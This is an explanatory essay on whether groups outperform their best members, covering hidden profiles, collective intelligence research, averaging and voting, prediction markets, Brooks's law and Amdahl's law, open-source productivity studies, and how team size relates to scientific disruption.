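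Majorities can prevail without the loyalty that Janis described. In the student president experiment, 25 groups began with three members favouring one candidate and the fourth favouring another. The majority's candidate won in 24 of them, even though the experimenters had put most of these students together at random. The lone members may have been persuaded rather than pressured, since three people can offer more arguments than one. Either way, the result shows that a lone member who has the right answer but can't prove it would rarely prevail.

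### How much of the loss can groups recover?

To avoid the loss caused by waiting one's turn, Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people first develop ideas alone and then meet to evaluate them. They later reviewed methods that others had tried and found that even the most successful only raised members to the level they would have reached by working individually. Groups can therefore recover the whole loss, but mostly by having members generate ideas separately.

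Hidden profiles are harder to fix. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed, so a remedy has to bring out more of it. One method is to assign expert roles. In 1995 Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum gave groups a murder mystery and told everyone which member had extra information about which suspect. These groups discussed more of the unshared clues and found the culprit more often. Telling members privately about their own expertise helped much less, presumably because the others didn't know what to ask them.

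Genuine disagreement also helps. In a 2002 study described by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups of three never solved a hidden profile if all their members began with the same preference. They solved it 5% of the time if one member disagreed with the other two, and 50% of the time if all three disagreed. But there were only three options, so a group whose members all disagreed always included someone who favoured the right one. The 2006 experiment avoided this problem by giving 135 groups four options. Groups that disagreed did better than unanimous groups even when all their members were initially wrong, apparently because they discussed the case more thoroughly. They did better still if somebody began with the right answer.

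If no one disagrees, a leader can ask somebody to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

Another common recommendation is that members write down their own estimates before they talk. This preserves disagreements that a confident first speaker might suppress. It may also keep people open to advice. *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller's finding that people who made judgements with a partner became more confident and took less input from others, which cancelled out the pair's advantage.

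However, the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment also formed their opinions alone, and they kept them even when the full facts supported a different conclusion. Independent estimates are therefore likely to help most when members' errors differ and a leader can combine their answers, and much less when everyone starts from the same misleading facts.

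## What do collective intelligence and the wisdom of crowds show?

Psychologists use "collective intelligence" mainly for a general ability that makes some groups better than others at many different tasks. "The wisdom of crowds" refers to the accuracy of an average or vote of many separate judgements, often by people who never meet. The research on group ability doesn't test whether groups are smarter than their best member. Pooled judgements do sometimes beat the best judge, and simple arithmetic shows when.

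### A general factor of group ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern as a general factor of intelligence, called g. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. Its two studies tested 699 people in 192 groups. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, and then played checkers against a computer. The second had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem.

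Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. The researchers extracted a single factor, c, from these correlations, a weighted sum of the task scores that captures as much of the variation between groups as possible. It accounted for 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second. The first factor in individual intelligence tests usually accounts for 30–50%.

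These percentages make the correlations between tasks look stronger than they are. If every pair of five tasks has the same correlation r, the first factor explains (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance, which is 42% when r is 0.28. Five uncorrelated tasks would still give 20%. Woolley and her colleagues got 31% and 35% with a method that counts only the variance the tasks share.

Members' own intelligence only weakly predicted their group's c. Across both studies, c had a correlation of 0.15 with the members' average score on an intelligence test and 0.19 with the top member's score, so the top member's score accounted for less than 4% of the variation in c. Groups had a higher c if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took more equal turns in conversation. Groups with more women also had a higher c, largely explained by the women's better scores on the eyes test.

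### The dispute over the factor

*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) re-examined six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups had made little effort. A group that isn't trying will score badly on everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied that Crede and Howardson had misread some of the evidence and that the data did not support the low-effort explanation, but agreed that the tests needed improvement.

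Bates and Gupta (2016) proposed in *Smart groups of smart people* that group intelligence is simply individual intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ, and for all of them in a statistical model that estimated the underlying group factor. Groups with more women or more equal turn-taking did no better.

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group collaborated predicted this factor best, followed by individual skill and then the group's composition. However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that all 22 studies came from Riedl's own team, only about half had been published, and the analysis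 left out other researchers' work, most of which was less favourable.

*g versus c*, an earlier review by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), also found that results differed sharply between research teams. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every attempt by independent authors had failed at least in part. But the review doesn't clearly support Bates and Gupta either. Members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06 with performance on a later group task across five samples, while c correlated at 0.26 across eight. Most of the studies were too small to measure such relationships reliably.

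Even supporters of the factor have begun to divide it into parts. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) favours a model with separate components for memory, attention and reasoning. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of earlier studies in which a single factor emerged only on tasks with a clear strategy and one correct answer. On such tasks, a member who has the right answer can usually show the others that it is right, so c may partly measure how reliably a group recognizes a right answer when a member proposes it.

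### Why the factor can't show that a group beats its best member

Suppose three groups score 70, 60 and 50 on each of five tasks. Because each group's score is the same on every task, a single factor explains all the variance. The calculation uses only the groups' scores, so the result would be the same whether their best members would have scored 40 or 90 alone. If every group improved by 20 points, some might overtake their best members, but c would not change.

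The weak correlation between c and the top member's intelligence means that the top member's test score doesn't help much in predicting which groups will do well. It doesn't show that groups outperform that person, because groups that ignored their most intelligent members would produce the same pattern. In the second study, 63 people also did the design task alone. Their results correlated at 0.33 with their intelligence, while groups' results correlated at 0.18 with their members' average intelligence. This could mean that groups made poorer use of their members' ability, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

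*Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) treats research on c and research on synergy as separate traditions. A test of c might be useful to someone choosing between two existing teams, but it wouldn't help a manager decide whether to give a problem to a team or to its best engineer.

### Averaging separate estimates

The best-known example of the wisdom of crowds is a contest at a livestock exhibition in Plymouth, England, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter. The statistician Francis Galton analysed their tickets in 1907. As Futility Closet's *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2014) recounts, the middle guess among about 800 was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.8%. But the percentiles that Galton published imply that nearly a tenth of the entrants came at least as close. The best guessers were therefore more accurate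 than the crowd, although nobody could have known beforehand who they were.

An identity explains why averages do so well. Let θ be the true value, sᵢ the estimate of judge i, and m the average of all the estimates. Then

(m − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the average estimate equals the judges' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. If sᵢ is a judge's estimate, m is the average estimate and θ is the true value, the judge's error is (sᵢ − m) + (m − θ). Squaring this and averaging over the judges gives the variance plus the squared error of the average estimate. The cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem.

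Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average estimate is never larger than the judges' average squared error. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the identity guarantees nothing more. Whether the average also beats the best judge depends on the estimates. In both cases below, the true value is 100.

| Estimates | Average | Judges' average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average | Best judge's squared error |
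|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 106, 107 | 101 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 1 | 36 |
| 110, 115, 120 | 115 | 241.7 | 16.7 | 225 | 100 |

In the first case, one judge guesses too low and two guess too high, so their errors nearly cancel. The average is off by 1, while the best judge is off by 6. In the second case, all three guess too high, and the average is off by 15, while the best judge is off by 10. An average can beat the best judge only if the estimates fall on both sides of the truth, because otherwise the other judges' larger errors pull the average farther from the truth than the best judge's estimate.

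Averaging the guesses of a bigger crowd reduces random error but not a shared bias. Suppose everyone tends to guess 10 too high and also makes an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20. The expected squared error of the average of n guesses is 10² + 20²/n, which is 500 for one person, 140 for ten and just over 100 for a thousand. An expert with no bias and a random error with a standard deviation of 9 has an expected squared error of 81, so she will usually do better than even a very large crowd like this.

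The identity implies that more varied estimates will produce a better average if the judges are no less accurate individually. Some advocates of diversity have left out this condition, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of Page's work, objects that this ignores what happens to the judges' own errors. If the judge who guessed 90 in the first case had guessed 60 instead, the variance would have risen from 61 to 481, but the squared error of the average would also have risen, from 1 to 81.

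Professional forecasters have much in common, including the published data they use. *Wisdom of crowds* tested averages of forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of economic forecasters. The average beat every individual in less than 2% of forecasts. This comparison is harsh because picking the best of dozens of forecasters afterwards rewards luck as well as skill.

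### Majority votes and independence

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied votes instead of averages. His jury theorem of 1785 concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If voters make independent errors and each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter's chance is below 50%, the majority's chance falls towards zero instead. This is why majority rule made groups whose members each solved 30% of problems perform worse than any one member.

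If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three people is right 65% of the time, a vote of 11 about 75% and a vote of 101 about 98%. In theory, it takes 17 such voters to match one person who is right 80% of the time, and a larger group can beat that person.

The independence condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because voters can make the same mistake without talking to one another. Suppose each voter is right 75% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, but only 15% of the time on the rest because everyone has read the same misleading newspaper article. The individual average is still 60%. But the jury's accuracy now approaches 75% as it grows and never exceeds it, so the person who is right 80% of the time is more accurate than a jury of any size.

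Condorcet's condition seems to imply that a crowd should avoid discussion. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) likewise say that an average is uncontroversially better than individual judgements when those judgements are largely unbiased and independent. Discussion can also make a crowd look as though it is becoming more accurate when its average isn't. Suppose the judges who guessed 90, 106 and 107 talk, and each moves halfway towards their average of 101. The average squared error of their individual guesses falls from 62 to 16, but the average guess is still 101. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) derives the general rule that the change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance.

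Discussion can improve the average too. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and his colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event for estimates such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. Averaging the agreed answers of only four groups gave a better estimate than averaging all the initial answers. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a follow-up study, posted as a preprint in 2025, that suggests why. Groups did better when they broke a question into parts, for instance by estimating how many storeys would match the tower's height and how tall each storey was. Telling groups to do this reduced their errors modestly, although the experiment had only 30 groups per condition. The method helped less when people used it alone and their answers were then averaged.

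These experiments compared the groups' answers with averages of individual answers, so they don't show whether the groups also beat their best members. They do show that independence is worth giving up if members can correct one another's reasoning instead of just copying one another's numbers.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model in which a varied group of problem solvers beats a group of the most able ones. The solvers look for the highest value among 2,000 positions on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checks the positions at those distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. Members of a group work in relay, each starting where the previous one got stuck, until none of them can find a higher value.

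Ten randomly chosen searchers beat the ten individually best by about two points. The best searchers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. In *When Differences Make A Difference*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that if the best people at some problem all have similar tools, it can be wise to include a less able person who has different ones. He adds that this argument supports only the kinds of diversity that go with different tools.

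Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes, among other things, that for every position except the best one, somebody in the population can find an improvement. If the organizers choose the top scorers from a large enough pool, they will all be copies of the single best searcher, so the group will get stuck wherever that searcher does. In a large enough random group, somebody will be able to find an improvement from any position except the best one.

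The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the Hong-Page theorem as published was missing an assumption and that the corrected version was trivial, because its conditions practically contain its conclusion. She also argued that the simulation showed the value of randomness in a search, which computer scientists already knew, rather than the value of diversity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* adds that the theorem's assumptions imply that the random group always reaches the correct answer unanimously. In a similar model without copies of the same problem solver, the group chosen for ability does better than the random group.

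Thompson seems to be right about the theorem, but the simulation is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Daniel Singer ran further simulations and argued in 2019 that diversity, not randomness, accounted for the result. That year he, Patrick Grim and other colleagues showed that the result depended on the landscape. When neighbouring positions had similar values, so that skill in one place carried over to others, groups of the best searchers could do better than random groups. Neither kind of group is therefore always better, and an employer would need to know which kind of landscape a real problem resembles.

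The model also makes teamwork unrealistically easy. Every searcher sees the exact value of every position it checks, so none ever rejects a better solution or accepts a worse one. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the answers are perfectly demonstrable. A board choosing between two airliners can't look up the value of each, and its members may talk one another out of the better choice.

### Prediction markets inside firms

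A prediction market lets people bet on a future event. In a typical market, a contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. Anyone who thinks this is too low can buy, which pushes the price up. Unlike a simple average, the price gives more weight to people willing to bet more, and people who keep losing have less money left to bet.

Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz published the main study of prediction markets inside companies in 2015, covering Google, Ford and an anonymous basic materials conglomerate. The markets had few traders and small prizes, and employees may have had reasons to favour an optimistic forecast. Even so, the markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the firms' own experts, with mean squared error up to 25% lower, which makes a typical error about 13% smaller.

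This is good evidence that a firm can know more than the expert it has put in charge of a forecast. It is weaker evidence that the market beats the firm's best forecaster, who may be somebody else. Google's markets were noticeably biased towards outcomes good for Google, and traders with more experience and better records tended to bet against the errors the study identified. So some employees probably had better estimates than the market price, at least early on. The errors generally shrank over time, apparently because traders learned and the less skilled ones left.

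### Forecasting teams and their best forecasters

The largest forecasting experiments come from a tournament on world events that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, partly because its analysts' forecasts had seldom been scored. Pavel Atanasov and his colleagues (2017) analysed forecasts of 261 events by more than 2,400 people, some of whom traded in prediction markets while others gave probabilities in polls. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the combined probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

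The last adjustment makes sense if forecasters hold different evidence. If four people think an event is 70% likely, each for a different reason, someone who knew all four reasons might put it at 90%, but the average of the four forecasts is still 70%. If they all have the same reason, 70% is probably about right.

In a 2024 study of the same tournament, Atanasov and his colleagues found that small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger, less selective ones, whether the crowds used markets or team polls. The study compared crowds with each other, so it doesn't show how often an elite team beats its own best forecaster.

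Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick addressed that question more directly in 2014, using simulations and 90 existing sets of judgements. Averaging the whole crowd worked well in some settings and badly in others, and so did relying on a single judge. Ranking the judges by recent accuracy and averaging the judgements of the top five was more dependable. An organization that does this needs only a few past results for each judge, and if its ranking is wrong, it loses much less than it would by following one person.

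## Why does adding people to a project not speed it up in proportion?

A firm that averages forecasts can add a forecaster without disturbing the others, because they don't need to talk to one another. But in most projects, each person's work has to fit with everyone else's. Much of the evidence on how this affects speed comes from software, partly because programmers leave a dated record of every change.

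### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks drew on his experience of managing OS/360, an operating system that IBM developed in the 1960s. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the project's peak. The system was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. One lesson Brooks drew, now known as Brooks's law, is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification.

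The book's title refers to the habit of measuring jobs in man-months, as if 12 people could do in one month what one person does in 12. Brooks thought this worked for picking cotton, where people can split the work and don't need to talk to each other. On a software project, newcomers create extra work. Somebody has to train them. The manager has to divide the work again, which wastes some of what the team has already done and lengthens testing. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep informed.

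Brooks gave an example in which three people have four months for a job estimated at 12 person-months. They take two months to reach a milestone planned for the end of the first. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months of work remain, and the team will finish after five months instead of four. The manager therefore adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress that month, and seven person-months of work remain when it ends.

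Five people can do seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, so the project would finish after 4.4 months. Training alone therefore doesn't make the project later. Brooks concluded that the project would take just as long as with the original team, because dividing the work again and testing it would add more work. That extra work would have to total three person-months for his conclusion to hold, and he gave no measurement of it.

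The timing also matters. Suppose the manager waits until the end of the fourth month to add two people, when the original team needs only one more month. If the newcomers need a month of training, the project finishes after 5.2 months instead of five. Counting only training, the two extra people speed up the project if the original team still needs more than a month and a half, and delay it if the team needs less. In both cases they add three person-months of labor, because two newcomers and their trainer each spend a month on training.

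Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick found a similar pattern in much more detailed computer simulations of software projects, described in a 1991 book. Adding people late always made a simulated project more expensive but did not always delay it. The simulations depend on assumptions about how quickly newcomers learn and how much of their colleagues' time they take up, so they don't show how often real managers add people too late.

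### The number of communication channels

If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Each person has n−1 colleagues, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Five people form 10 pairs, ten people form 45, and 50 people form 1,225.

Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it with each colleague. In a team of five, each person has 38 hours left for other work, and the team has 190 hours in total. In a team of 50, each person has only 15.5 hours left, for a total of 775. The total peaks at 820 hours with 40 or 41 people. Beyond that, each new member takes up more of the others' time than he or she contributes.

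Brooks cited figures that Joel Aron, a manager at IBM, had collected from nine large software systems. Each programmer produced an average of about 10,000 instructions a year on systems with very few interactions between people and parts, 5,000 on systems with some interactions and 1,500 on systems with many. Communication probably explains some of this difference, but systems whose parts interact heavily are probably also harder to write for other reasons.

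### What modules and managers cost

Real projects avoid most of these channels by dividing the product into modules and giving each one to a team with its own leader. Modules are parts that affect one another only through agreed connections called interfaces. The people who build a car's radio need to know the size of the slot and the voltage of the battery, but they don't need to talk to the people who design the engine. If 50 people work in five teams of ten and only the leaders talk across teams, there are 225 channels within teams and 10 among the leaders, for a total of 235 instead of 1,225.

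Brooks favoured a more radical version, proposed by Harlan Mills, in which one chief programmer designs and writes each part of the system while about nine other people test, edit and otherwise support that work. A project of 200 people then needs to coordinate only 20 designers, who form 190 pairs, whereas 200 equal colleagues would form 19,900. Brooks reported excellent results, but from only one small trial.

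Fred Brooks did not think a small team could replace a large organization. Even if ten programmers were each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and gained another factor of seven from having so few people to talk to, they would have needed about ten years to build OS/360, which took around 5,000 person-years. So a large staff can waste most of its effort and still finish sooner than a small, brilliant one.

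One drawback of modules is that somebody has to specify them before others can build them. For OS/360, a manager with ten system designers said they could write the specifications in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised his 150 programmers could do it on time, and Brooks gave them the job. They also finished three months late, and Brooks estimated that their less coherent design added a year to debugging. This is only Brooks's recollection, but it suggests that using 15 times as many people saved no time on a task that required a single consistent design.

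Dividing work into modules can also lead teams to meet their own targets at the expense of the product. Each OS/360 team had a limit on how much memory its part could use. Programmers who exceeded it split their programs into pieces and loaded them from disk when needed, which met the limit but was slow. When IBM simulated the whole system, one of its compilers (programs that translate code for the computer) processed only five statements a minute.

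People who work on separate modules also know less about the rest of the project. Brooks tried to prevent this by giving every programmer all the documentation. Within six months each copy was about five feet thick, and programmers had to file some 150 changed pages a day. The computer scientist David Parnas recommended that programmers not see the inner workings of other people's modules. Brooks objected that this would be disastrous unless the interfaces were perfectly defined, but he conceded in the 1995 edition of his book that Parnas had been right. Managers can carry information between teams instead, but this takes time and they leave things out, which is one reason firms don't grow without limit.

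### Steps that have to follow one another

Even if communication cost nothing, extra people couldn't speed up the serial part of a job. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computer processors in 1967, and it applies equally well to workers. Suppose one worker would take one year to do a job. A share s of the job is serial, and n workers can divide the rest perfectly. Together they take s + (1−s)/n years, so

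speed-up = 1/(s + (1−s)/n)

| Serial share of the job | Speed-up with 10 workers | Speed-up with 100 workers | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a fifth of a job can't be divided among workers, ten workers are only 3.6 times as fast as one, and adding another 90 raises that only to 4.8. Real teams will do worse, because this calculation leaves out training and communication.

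Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people with more processors often take on bigger jobs. If nine of ten workers wait for 20% of a project while the tenth does the serial steps, and all ten work in parallel for the other 80%, a single worker would need 8.2 times as long to do the same work. An organization can therefore accomplish much more by growing, even if it hardly finishes any single task sooner.

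Most of the work of developing a new idea usually has to be done in sequence. Someone trying to prove a theorem may not know which intermediate result to look for until the previous attempt has failed, so they have nothing to hand to an assistant before then. Explaining a half-formed idea well enough for somebody else to continue it can also take longer than continuing it alone. Brooks made the related point that in programming and other creative work, people discover the gaps in their ideas only when they try to carry them out.

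Extra people can still help by trying different approaches at the same time. If there are four approaches to a problem, each takes a month to test and only one works, four people will find it in a month, while one person will need two and a half months on average. But if the next step depends on what they find, none of them can start it until the month is over.

The same arithmetic limits how much AI coding tools can speed up a project if they help with only part of the work. Brooks recommended scheduling a third of the time for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing. By these figures, a tool that wrote code instantly would make the project only 1.2 times as fast. A tool that made both coding and testing five times as fast would make the project 2.1 times as fast, and planning would then take up most of the remaining time. These shares are a rule of thumb from the 1970s and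 will differ between projects. The gain would also be smaller if reviewing the tool's code took longer than reviewing a colleague's.

### Evidence from open-source projects

Volunteers and paid programmers from many organizations write open-source software together, and anyone can inspect the record of their changes. Two research groups used these records to study how output varies with team size and reached opposite conclusions.

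In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of active developers with the number of commits (batches of changes submitted by a developer). On average, the number of commits grew in proportion to the number of active developers raised to the power 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied commits by about 2.5. This faster-than-proportional growth was largely confined to projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers.

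They suggested that developers prompt one another to do more, for instance when one person's change reveals a mistake that another can fix. They also suggested that a few people write most of the code, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. Output per person would then rise with group size even if nobody became more productive by working with others. The causation may also run the other way, since a busy week before a release could attract more developers and lead each of them to do more.

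In 2016 Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer studied 58 software projects, each with more than 50 contributors, and reported that larger teams were less productive per person. In a reply published the same year, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette reported that commits per active developer fell by about 15% with each doubling of team size, although team size explained only 16% of the variation. Productivity fell most in projects where growth had led developers to build on more of their colleagues' changes, which suggests that coordination was part of the problem.

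Sornette and his colleagues measured team size by counting only people active in the same five days, while Scholtes and his colleagues counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. Suppose ten regular developers each make ten commits a week, and another 90 people each make one commit over the 295 days. On the longer count, the team grows from 10 people to 100, but its weekly output rises only from 100 commits to about 102, so output per member falls by 90%. On the shorter count, these occasional contributors add only one or two people to the team at a time and hardly affect the result.

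Both groups later suggested that they disagreed because they had studied different projects. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying each group's method to the other's projects, and found that the choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. With Sornette's method, output grew faster than team size in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. With Scholtes's method, it grew more slowly than team size in 130 of the 159 projects that Gut and Goldman could identify from Sornette's sample.

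Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette's method apparently left out periods in which team size and output had no statistically significant relationship, including many in which extra developers had added little. When Gut and Goldman put those periods back, output grew more slowly than team size in 30 of the 206 projects, up from 4.

Scholtes's method included the first days of each project, when a few developers often upload code that they or others wrote earlier. This makes small teams look extremely productive. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of projects whose output grew faster than team size from 29 out of 217 to 76 out of 207. After these corrections, 85% of projects still showed such growth under Sornette's method, compared with 37% under Scholtes's. Gut and Goldman did not test how much of the remaining gap comes from counting team members over different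 lengths of time.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) sampled 201 projects across the whole range of team sizes to avoid a biased selection. Individual productivity fell strongly as teams grew, and changes in how developers worked on one another's code could explain the decline. Gut and Goldman note that teams of fewer than 20 were an exception, with slight economies of scale. Scholtes and both of his earlier co-authors also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent check. But Sornette's group also found the strongest gains in small projects, so both sides agree that growth helps less as a project gets larger.

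These studies don't test Brooks's law directly, because open-source projects seldom have a fixed job to finish by a fixed date. A developer can also make many commits without improving the program. Commercial data come closer to the situation Brooks described but are also inconclusive. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Lavazza and colleagues in which most kinds of industrial project showed no statistically clear economies or diseconomies of scale. Projects written in Java and Visual Basic showed economies of scale, while those written in the older language PL/I showed diseconomies.

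## Do larger research teams reach deeper insights, or only more results?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts imagines mathematical problems graded by difficulty, where several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve a level 10 problem. Human society as a whole then can't solve one either, however many mathematicians it employs. The first AI system to solve one would surpass all of humanity, even though it would be only slightly better than the best mathematician.

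If research works like this, adding people produces more solutions at level 9 and none at level 10. The software studies don't test whether it does, because commit counts measure throughput, not depth of insight.

Grace's conclusion follows if each problem has a single level of difficulty and one person has to solve all of it. But a level 10 problem might consist of 20 steps, each at level 9 or below, and a group could solve it one step at a time. A step might also be at level 10 for a geometer and level 7 for a statistician. Somebody still has to find the steps, and splitting the problem doesn't help if that is itself a level 10 problem.

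### Why teams have replaced solitary researchers

In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed 19.9 million research articles and 2.1 million American patents. Over 45 years, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. The share of mathematics papers with more than one author also rose, from 19% to 57%, so expensive laboratories can't be the only reason for the increase.

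Papers by teams also attracted more citations. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s the most cited papers were more likely to come from solo authors, but by 2000 a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Excluding self-citations reduced the teams' advantage by only 5–10%.

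These figures compare typical teams with typical solo authors, so they provide little evidence about strong synergy. A team's best member might have written an equally influential paper alone. Teams also use more people. If three researchers could each have written a solo paper in the time they spent on a joint paper, the three solo papers would together have received more citations than the joint one. Citations measure attention, which a paper can attract by describing a handy laboratory method, without solving a hard problem.

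Jones argued in 2009 that each generation of researchers must learn more existing knowledge before it can add anything new. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, or by specializing more narrowly and working with people who know the rest. Suppose an advance requires mastery of four fields and each takes eight years to learn. One person would need 32 years of study before starting, while four specialists could start after eight. Almost no individual could make the advance alone, even if no part of it is exceptionally hard. Adding people overcomes this obstacle, as long as the specialists can explain enough of their fields to one another.

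In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming proposed that collaboration makes very poor inventions less likely, because colleagues reject bad ideas, and breakthroughs more likely, because colleagues have more ideas to combine. They were arguing against the view that lone inventors might produce more breakthroughs because their results vary more.

How much a team helps seems to depend on whether the work can be split. In *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* (2020), Tian Heong Chan and his colleagues studied American patents from 1985 to 2009 and counted the most cited 5% in each product class as breakthroughs. Working alone made a breakthrough less likely for utility patents, which cover how a product works, but not for design patents, which cover how it looks. Goizueta Business School's *Innovation* (2020) contrasts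 a Dell computer, where different people can improve different parts, with the Coca-Cola bottle, whose shape has to succeed as a whole.

Chan and his colleagues found the same pattern within utility patents. Lone inventors did relatively better on inventions that were hard to break into parts, apparently because teams found work on them harder to coordinate. Lone inventors who had previously worked with others could even outperform teams on such inventions. Some of the benefit of collaborating may therefore be knowledge that a person can later use alone.

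### Do small teams disrupt and large teams develop?

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans argued in 2019 that citation counts hide a difference between small and large teams. Their study, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. It used an index that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017 to measure whether a work displaces earlier research or builds on it.

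The idea is that if a paper starts a new line of research, later authors will cite it without citing the work it was based on. If it extends existing research, they will tend to cite both. Let N_F be the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, N_B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and N_R the number that cite only its references. Then

disruption index = (N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R)

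The index runs from −1 for work that purely develops earlier research to +1 for work that completely displaces it. In the middle column below, a new paper scores +0.4 based on ten later papers.

| Later papers that cite | Original reference list | One more reference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new paper | 6 | 3 |
| The new paper and at least one reference | 2 | 5 |
| Only the references | 2 | 12 |
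| **Disruption index** | **+0.4** | **−0.1** |

The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers controlled for subject and compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, so the effect isn't only due to scientists who are more original preferring small teams.

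The last column of the table shows the main problem with the index. The new paper makes the same contribution but also cites a popular earlier paper. Three of the six later papers that were counted as citing only the new paper also cite the popular one, and ten others cite the popular one but not the new paper. The score falls from +0.4 to −0.1. Reference lists have grown over the decades, and *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that this growth makes science look less disruptive over time than it is.

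Larger teams also cite more references. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), teams of 20 scored well below solo authors on the disruption index, but slightly above them once the analysis controlled for citations and the length of the reference list. Pairs still scored a little below solo authors.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from team papers until the reference lists for every team size were about as long as those of solo papers. The disruption index then rose with team size instead of falling. They also proposed a new measure, 1D, which calculates the index for each reference separately and averages the results. It rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. A randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98%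 of the time on 1D, compared with 73% on the standard index.

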